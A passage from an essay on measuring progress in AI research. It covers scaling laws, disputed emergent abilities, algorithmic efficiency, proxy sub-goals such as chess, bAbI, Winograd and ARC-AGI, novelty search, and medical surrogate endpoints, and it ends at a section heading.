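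Chinchilla's proportions are best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models for longer than Chinchilla recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to use afterwards. The formula isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws. In one test of long-range extrapolation, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's (1.57 against 9.82), but in another the two errors were nearly equal (2.32 against 2.46).

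### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls fairly smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks can stay near zero for several sizes and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. They listed 137 examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes the well-known case of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

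Part of this jump comes from the choice of models. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is more than 13 times the size of the second, so we can't tell from these figures how steep the rise was between the last two.

The scoring rule can also create a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. The average loss on the answer's tokens is −ln p. In the table, each model has half the loss of the one before.

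| Loss per token | Each token right (p) | Average number right out of ten | All ten right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

The largest gain in correct tokens came between the first two models, but anyone who looked only at complete answers would conclude that those two lacked the ability and that the later models had suddenly acquired it.

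Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. They rescored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, and found that the models improved gradually with size. Small tests can also hide ability. A model that gets 1.8% of answers right will fail all of 50 questions about 40% of the time, so it may look completely incapable. When they generated more test questions, even the weaker models did better than chance at getting the whole answer right.

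"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" searched BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that most of its metrics never showed emergence, a sudden jump in performance as models get larger. The paper also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 may be only one token away from the right answer, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also think that the threshold in the search of BIG-Bench was too high. A result counted as emergent only if the difference between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call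 that a jump.

The first objection also applies to smoother metrics in general. Partial credit makes progress visible earlier, which helps with forecasting, but someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets only most of the digits right. For that person, the sudden rise in complete answers is a real change in the model's usefulness, even if, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, researchers could have predicted it.

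Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, for instance in modular arithmetic and in writing words in the phonetic alphabet. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models of three sizes on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, and still found jumps when they used the Brier score or the probability assigned to the correct choice. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp changes in the loss itself as they varied the size of the model or the share of invented biographies mixed into web text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some discontinuities may be genuine.

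Zhao and colleagues offer perhaps the most useful explanation of why an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained 200 to 250 small Transformers at each size on counting and addition, with different random seeds. Around the size where the ability appeared, each run either learned the task or failed, and the chance of success rose smoothly with model size. With only one run per size, which is all most laboratories can afford for large models, the curve might look sudden or gradual depending on luck. The split between successful and failed runs remained when they repeated the analysis with a continuous metric on partly retrained language models.

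Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of public models and found no sharp jumps on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against emergence than it seems, because the models differed in design and training. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still rise gradually.

The cause of a jump may not matter much to someone who tests new ideas on small models. A score near zero can mean that the method doesn't work, that the metric doesn't show its progress, or that the seed was unlucky. A smoother metric and more seeds help distinguish these cases, but they can't reveal an ability that only larger models learn.

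### How often scores follow the loss

Developers want to predict a large model's task scores from small models. They usually predict the large model's loss with a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score with a second fitted curve. The second step has some basis, because models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar task scores.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the task scores of small models can be used to predict those of larger ones. They re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how scores changed as the models' loss fell. In 18 tasks, or 39%, the scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. In the other 28, the scores changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit a line, showed no trend, or fell as the models improved.

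The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Some of the models were trained on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss when researchers measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on program code. One probable reason is that RedPajama contains more code, so its models predict code well without being better at conversation. When researchers compare training data this way, their choice of text for measuring the loss can therefore change which data seems better.

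Trends also differed between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a consistent trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other study covered a wider range and found one.

The BoolQ result suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look more regular with larger models or better measurements, and Lourie and colleagues say that improved techniques may overcome the problem. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. But the tasks were well known, and a researcher who assumed that each would follow a line would have been wrong about most of them.

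### Progress that appears only at scale

If methods differ in how fast they improve with size, the usual estimates of progress need correcting too. Researchers often measure progress by how much less computing power is needed to reach a given loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a roughly 22,000-fold gain in this measure between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most components contributed a factor of less than 2. The separate gains, including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Including generous published estimates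 for innovations they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76. That left more than 99% of the gain unaccounted for at small scale.

They then compared how the designs improve with size. An early Transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate, so the innovations between them helped about as much at every size tested. LSTMs improved more slowly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

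The gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, was a factor of 352. Changing from Kaplan and colleagues' proportions to Chinchilla's added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains depend on the size of the experiment. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, and by that measure these two make up 88% of the total.

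The choice of baseline can change how fast algorithms appear to improve. Suppose developers take a Transformer with one improvement that always halves its computing needs, and train larger versions every year. Their algorithms appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but when compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2, with no progress after the first year. A steadily rising efficiency curve may therefore reflect only increased spending on computing, so it can't show whether anyone is still finding better methods.

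The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so Gundlach and colleagues were extrapolating from small models, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, their main conclusion held, but the exact factors depend heavily on that difference. The 2024 study had found that changes in the exponents contributed little, though it relied on published results from many different models instead of controlled experiments.

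*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models, but suggests this may instead be because researchers looked for algorithms that suit large scale as computing budgets grew. If budgets had stayed small, they might have found more improvements for small models. The record of past gains can't settle this alone, since nobody knows what researchers would have found with smaller budgets.

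Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, like method B in the earlier example. A laboratory that screens ideas on small models would discard them. It could instead compare how fast each method improves as models grow, but that requires good settings at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and they concede that thorough tuning might narrow the gap they measured. They expect that other designs might need as much work as Transformers, which the field took years to learn how to scale.

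## Sub-goals that were reached without bringing the goal closer

Researchers often start with an easier task when they can't test an idea at full scale or don't yet know what the finished system would look like. The task is a sub-goal if they pursue it because they expect solving it to bring a larger goal closer. Chess was one such task in the 1960s, when nobody could test a program for general intelligence but it was easy to check whether the program won.

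This expectation rests on the assumption that solving the task requires an ability that is also needed for the larger goal. If the task can be solved without that ability, researchers may well find such a solution first, because it is usually easier.

Even a sub-goal that requires the right ability may be much further from the goal than it looks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, discussed this problem in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes the first-step fallacy as the tendency to treat an initial success as a promise, or even a guarantee, of spectacular later ones. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, an earlier book by Dreyfus described numerous small successes that led to overconfidence. The mistake is to infer later progress from an early success,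 though some early successes are followed by it. For example, LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, belongs to the same broad family of methods as today's systems.

### Chess and the racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), researchers seem to have meant that chess was familiar and relatively simple but could still yield valid knowledge about more complex systems.

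IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The AI pioneer John McCarthy was not very impressed, and in *AI as Sport* (1997) he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for races: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

Human chess players consider only a few promising moves in each position, and early chess programs did something similar, called forward pruning. With about 40 possible moves per position, a program that looks four moves ahead without pruning has to examine 40⁴, or 2.56 million, sequences. If it keeps only the best five moves each time, it examines 625. But early programs sometimes pruned good moves, so around 1969 programmers gave up pruning and relied on faster computers to check every move. This made the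 programs play better, but work on tournament chess no longer included research on how to recognise a promising move.

An early Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar move had failed elsewhere. Later programs abandoned this technique too. People also divide the board into regions, think about each separately, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy pointed out that people would play almost as well on a board of 8 by 32 squares, but the programs of the time couldn't have searched deeply on it.

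McCarthy still thought chess was a good sub-goal if tournaments severely limited computing power, for instance by allowing one second per move on identical machines. Winning would then require better ideas about search.

McCarthy's essay was less accurate about Go. He thought that Go programs were weak because dividing the board was "absolutely necessary" for the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo later mastered Go with neural networks that selected promising moves and evaluated positions. This is a kind of pruning, as McCarthy expected, but nobody had to program a procedure for dividing the board. AlphaGo's combination of self-play and reinforcement learning influenced other research, so board games did eventually yield a more widely useful method, two decades after a machine had reached the sub-goal in chess by other means. Writing in Science about AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, Kasparov argued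 that chess was still useful as a laboratory of cognition even though machines had long been unbeatable at it.

### Twenty toy tasks

Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook tried to choose sub-goals more systematically. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), they divided reading comprehension into 20 skills and wrote a simulation that generated as many short stories as needed. The resulting set of tasks is called bAbI. In one story, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. A program has to combine the first two facts to say where the football is. Other tasks test counting, negation or finding a route between rooms.

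The team had a good reason to use toy problems. Simple models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less, so researchers who work only with large collections of real text can get stuck on simple models. Artificial tasks might help them move beyond those models. Weston and colleagues called the tasks prerequisites. By this they meant that a program that failed one would probably fail on real tasks of the same kind, but a program that solved all 20 was not necessarily close to understanding language.

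They set the pass mark at 95%, with 1,000 training questions per task. An LSTM, the standard network for text at the time, passed none of the tasks and averaged 49%. The best version of their own memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and looks up the relevant ones, passed 16 and averaged 93%. It had the advantage that its training data marked which sentences were relevant. The tasks soon inspired several new designs, and one of these also did well on some real text.

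In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) found that both pretrained language models and networks designed for bAbI solved the original tasks with over 99% accuracy. They then built a generator for stories that combined skills. A model that had learned to follow objects in some stories and to interpret pronouns in others might now have to do both: "John picked up the football. Then he went to the kitchen. Where is the football?" On these tests, accuracy fell by 30–50% for the pretrained models and by 50–80% for the specialised networks.

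The original tasks had therefore hidden a large difference between the two approaches. Pretraining brought large gains on SQuAD, a popular set of questions about real text, but it could hardly improve the already perfect scores on bAbI. A researcher who relied on bAbI in those years would have had little reason to prefer pretraining, the basis of the current paradigm. Weston and colleagues had themselves asked for tests on real data and for harder tasks that combined skills, but the 20 tasks stayed largely the same.

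### A test of common sense

The Winograd Schema Challenge was more ambitious. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's imitation game. A typical question comes in two versions:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large. What is too large?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

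The answer to the first question is the trophy, and the answer to the second is the suitcase. Since only one word differs, a rule such as "choose the most recent noun" is right for one version and wrong for the other. The test uses one version at random, so the rule does no better than chance. Only a program with some knowledge of trophies and suitcases seemed able to do well.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a 2016 contest on 60 similar problems, the best of six programs got 58% right. In May 2019 a program reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another reached 90.1%. Both used pretrained language models that were trained further on problems of the same type.

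In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the challenge's sentences, that it would attract clever brute-force techniques that did not address the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the retrospective, was a graduate student when he built the first program that did much better than chance.

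Part of the success came from flaws in the test. About 13.6% of the sentences were easy to solve by word association. For example, people often talk about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these and other flaws in the evaluation, the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's original organisers, had assumed that a computer would have to resolve pronouns the way people seem to, by reasoning from common knowledge. They now consider that assumption a mistake, and they saw little evidence that the successful models could apply common sense consistently.

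That was a fair assessment of the models of the time. But pretraining, the approach that solved the challenge, later produced systems that can do far more than resolve pronouns. In hindsight, the sudden rise in 2019 was weak evidence that those models had common sense and rather good evidence that their method was promising. The organisers had designed the test only to show whether a system had common sense. They had also expected that a system able to solve it would acquire further knowledge by itself, and they may have been closer to the truth about this than the retrospective suggests.

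### Continual learning without learning continually

Sometimes one simple experiment can show that a task doesn't require the ability it is supposed to test. Continual learning aims to build systems that keep acquiring knowledge without losing what they already know. A neural network that learns to recognise cats and dogs, and then trains only on ships and lorries, tends to forget the animals, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually study it by training a network on a few categories of an image collection at a time, and they have developed many special techniques to protect earlier knowledge.

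Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (*GDumb*, 2020) tried a method with no such technique. It stores images in a limited memory as they arrive and keeps the number per category equal. If the memory is full and a new category appears, it deletes a random image from the largest category. When someone asks for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the images in memory, so the network has no earlier learning to forget.

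On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy with a memory of 1,000 images. The best specialised method in the same comparison reached 49.3%. GDumb used the same training settings in every experiment, without tuning. On one benchmark it trained in 60 seconds, while the specialised methods took 250 to 5,238 seconds on a faster processor.

GDumb did worse than some specialised methods in certain settings. When researchers divided the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups and let each method revisit the images of the current group, GDumb averaged 45.2% with 2,000 stored images, compared with 63.8% for the best specialised method. It also lost to some methods when the memory was very small. *FETCH* (2024), which builds on GDumb, adds that privacy rules or licences may forbid storing the images at all.

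So specialised methods do help under certain conditions. But on the benchmarks where GDumb won, the highest published scores had not required continual learning, and researchers could not have discovered this by comparing specialised methods only with one another. A later study, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), tested another part of the problem, the features that networks learn from a stream of images. It replaced them with random features, which consistently did better.

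### Puzzles that nobody can practise

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 as a sub-goal that would be hard for the dominant methods. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this definition, a chess program trained on millions of games may be less intelligent than a person who learns to play passably in an afternoon. A system can always get a good score on familiar tasks through more practice, so the test has to consist of unfamiliar ones.

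Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling all closed shapes with yellow. The program then has to apply the rule to a new grid and produce every cell of the result. A grid of 10 by 10 cells and ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so guessing will almost certainly fail. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also emphasises this difference from similar-looking visual tests that offer a choice of answers. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret.

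ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to experiment to work out what the controls do, how the game works and what the aim is. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, to measure how efficiently it learns. At launch, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

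| Version | Earlier result | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 45% (Tiny Recursive Model, 2025) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% (contest winner, 2025) | 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up, September 2026); 72.56% (contest winner, December 2026); 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, special set-up, December 2026) |

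The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, a foundation, runs the benchmark and an annual contest. Contest entries must run offline, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the large commercial models.

ARC Prize (2025) credited much of the rise in scores to "refinement loops", in which a program improves its answer over many rounds. The 2025 contest also produced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that works this way. General-purpose language models then caught up. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both of the older versions at negligible cost per task, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

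Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older parts of it. (That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's own headline gives a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.) Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they were available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but he didn't accept software made for ARC itself. Software made for particular games may not help on new ones. At the launch, The Decoder described a hand-made program that raised a model's score to 97.1% on a game the program's makers knew, but left it at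 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Two readings of the ARC record

The organisers consider ARC a success because it showed that pretraining alone left models lacking something, reflected the improvement when developers began training models to reason at length, and encouraged people to publish new methods. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. The model had translated some games into algebra, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

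Sceptics can point out that developers knew the benchmark's format by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar games, though there is no evidence that it used the actual test games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on the benchmark, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. The benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says that even carefully built puzzle sets become vulnerable once developers create training data aimed at them.

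The Tiny Recursive Model's score of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 fits both readings. It is evidence that a small, unusual design can compete on a hard problem, which a benchmark open to new paradigms should show. But the network can only solve grid puzzles, so a fair share of the test evidently didn't require general intelligence.

Low scores were just as easy to misread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, before it scored 7.8% on the benchmark's games. Someone who took that score as a measure of the model's distance from general intelligence would have badly underestimated what it could already do.

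I think the record supports a modest version of the organisers' claim. Each version of ARC identified something that people did easily and the models of its day did badly, and developers then worked on it. ARC has been less successful as a way of finding an alternative to the current paradigm, since large language models now do very well on all three versions. The time a version lasted also shrank. Models did badly on the first for about five years, but on the third they went from under 1% to above 60% in six months.

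### When the objective points the wrong way

A careful choice of task doesn't help if the measure of progress towards it is misleading. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley study this problem in evolutionary computation, where programs improve through random variation and selection. They call an objective deceptive if rewarding apparent progress towards it is likely to lead to a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they first have to push them further in.

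Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controls each robot. It receives the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and it decides how to turn and move. The experiment begins with a population of 250 simple networks and proceeds as follows:

1. Each robot gets a fixed amount of time in the maze, and the program records where it ends up.
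2. The program gives the robot's network a score.
3. Networks with high scores produce slightly altered copies, which can also gain new connections.
4. The process repeats until a robot finishes within five units of the goal, or until 250,000 robots have had their turn.

Only the score differs between the methods. In goal-directed search, a robot scores higher the closer it ends to the goal in a straight line. In novelty search, its score is its average distance from the k most similar results so far:

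ρ(x) = (1/k) × [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k) ]

Here x is the place where the robot ended, and μ₁ to μ_k are the nearest places where other robots ended, including those in an archive of earlier, unusual results. The distance is squared. Suppose k is 3, and one robot stops in a dead end close to the goal, 1, 2 and 3 units from where the nearest earlier robots ended. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Another robot ends in a remote corner, 10, 12 and 15 units from where the nearest earlier robots ended, so its novelty is about 156. Novelty search therefore favours the robot in the corner, although goal-directed search would favour the one in the dead end.

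In a control condition, the program selected networks at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, goal-directed search also succeeded every time but needed three times as many attempts (an average of 56,334, compared with 18,274). The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, and a robot has to move well away from the goal to find the real route. There, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes for goal-directed search in the hard maze.)

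Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was distance walked. Rewarding distance tends to favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible, and it gives no credit for a clumsy stepping motion if the robot falls over early.

### From mazes to research

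Lehman and Stanley believe that this applies far beyond robots. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) suggests that searching for fixed objectives may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. They argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it helps to measure how close you are to it. The intermediate steps, or stepping stones, often don't resemble the result. Their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument to science and education, and recommends following what is new and interesting over measuring progress towards distant goals.

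Researchers already disagreed about how common deception is. *Abandoning Objectives* cites some who thought its importance was exaggerated and one who concluded that only deceptive problems are really hard. The maze experiments can't settle the disagreement, because Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive.

The maze without outer walls is a more serious problem for the general thesis. Robots could always find a new place to stop by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs. Research seems to me more like this open maze than the closed one, because there is no limit to the number of new but useless methods. However, this is not an argument for returning to goal-directed search, which did no better in the open maze.

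Novelty search also depends on someone knowing which differences should count as new. In the maze, the program compared the places where robots stopped. The goal was also a place where a robot could stop, so a search that visited every reachable place would find it. When Lehman and Stanley instead compared robots only by their distance from the goal, robots in different corridors could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

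A better objective would probably have helped as well. If the score had been the distance along the corridors instead of the straight-line distance, each step in the right direction would have counted as progress. But computing that score requires knowing the route, and researchers working towards general intelligence don't know the route to it.

Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for finding a rough solution, which goal-directed search can then improve. They don't claim that it is better in general. In a study they cite, searching for novelty alone reached the goal fastest, but searching for both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact solutions.

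### Choosing sub-goals deliberately

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside defend the opposite approach in the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*. They argue that metrics drive the field whether or not people want them to, so anyone who cares about a neglected problem should design a metric for it. The hard part is turning a vague idea into what they call a microcosm, a task small enough to measure that still contains the important features of the problem. Hendrycks has experience with this, having helped create the MMLU knowledge test.

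Much of their advice is about getting other researchers to take part. A benchmark should produce a single number, start with low scores, and come with a method that already improves on the simplest baseline. Its examples should also vary in many ways, so that no single trick solves it. They prefer mathematics problems written by people to problems generated by a program, because a generator can produce endless examples that all have the same structure, as happened with the bAbI stories.

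They also want a test large enough to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes a few thousand questions. Kocijan and colleagues, by contrast, defend the small size of the Winograd set, arguing that a hundred sentences are plenty to tell a program that guesses from one that performs like a person. A small, difficult test can show whether a program has reached human performance, but researchers who want to get there through many small improvements need a more precise measure.

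Such a scale brings back the problem of deception, because it rewards methods that can already make a little progress. If a benchmark has to come with a method that improves the score, its designers will tend to choose problems that current methods can handle. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that people may solve a benchmark without solving the problem behind it. They propose building new benchmarks that expose what is missing, which ARC's organisers have done twice.

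GDumb suggests a less demanding precaution. Before a field adopts a sub-goal, someone can try seriously to reach it without the ability it is meant to require. Prabhu and colleagues needed only one ordinary graphics card for their experiments, but dozens of specialised methods had already appeared by the time they published. No one could have run this check on the Winograd sentences in 2011, however, because the language models that eventually solved them did not exist.

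## Why it is hard to measure progress towards a new paradigm

Suppose a small team believes that its unusual kind of learning program would overtake large language models if it received the same funding. A funder asks for evidence. The team can offer benchmark scores, the loss of its small prototypes, or the number of examples the program needs to learn a task. The funder then has to decide whether any of these numbers indicates how far the approach could go, and there is a fairly strong argument that nobody knows this:

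1. A proxy deserves trust only if it has tracked later success in past cases.
2. Changes of paradigm have been few, and unlike one another.
3. Researchers developed today's tests, computers and baselines around current methods, which may give those methods an advantage.

If all of this is true, no metric is known to rank candidate paradigms well. One of the existing metrics may do so, but nobody could tell which.

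### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a trial that waits to see who survives is slow and expensive. They often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a classic case in which this went wrong.

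After a heart attack, some people have irregular beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These people are almost four times as likely to die from heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs that suppressed the beats effectively, for use in patients with severe or life-threatening symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had tested whether they lowered the death rate.

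The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial checked whether drugs that improved a surrogate, irregular heartbeats, also reduced deaths. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and one of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 75% of them. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) lists the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown.

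Fleming and DeMets conclude that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A valid surrogate must correlate with the outcome and also capture the treatment's whole effect on it, including effects that occur by other routes. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality by 1%. In a later trial, another drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30%.

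Evidence for a surrogate may therefore hold only for one kind of treatment. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that work through the immune system. Researchers often judge cancer drugs by the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, the correlation between the effect on shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). Chemotherapy attacks tumours differently, so what researchers know about shrinkage as a surrogate in chemotherapy may not apply to checkpoint inhibitors. Similarly, a metric that has worked well for neural networks may not work for a new paradigm.

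Researchers can validate a surrogate, though. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets warned that doctors might misjudge new drugs by relying on blood pressure. By 2020, DeMets and colleagues cited it as a validated surrogate for trials of blood-pressure drugs. Validating it took many trials that also recorded what happened to the patients.

### Learning from 307 past experiments

Internet companies have more past cases to learn from, because they test changes to their products all the time and keep the results. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 such tests from a recommendation system. The company cared about a long-term outcome but wanted to decide sooner, using short-term metrics. They defined the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true long-term effect:

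quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. "Noise" is the variance of the measurement error in the new test, and "signal" is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests.

Suppose metric A has an r of 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8 in a small test. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8), or 0.30. Metric B has an r of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44, so its quality is 0.5/√(1 + 0.44), or 0.42, which makes it the better choice. With 100 times as many users, the ratios shrink to 0.08 and 0.0044, and A is better, with a quality of 0.87 against 0.50 for B. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the metrics themselves.

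Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics, with weights that suited the size of each test, and evaluated the result on tests they had held back. The combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero, the chance that proxy and outcome move in the same direction is

1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π

which comes to about 60% here, not far above a coin toss. (The proxy was more useful when both results were statistically clear. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards agreement between clear results and penalises contradictions, it reached 0.666.)

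The method also assumes that a new experiment comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption and warn that the method may fail when conditions change a lot. Successive changes to a recommendation system are probably much alike, but a new paradigm differs from earlier ones almost by definition.

### Five cases

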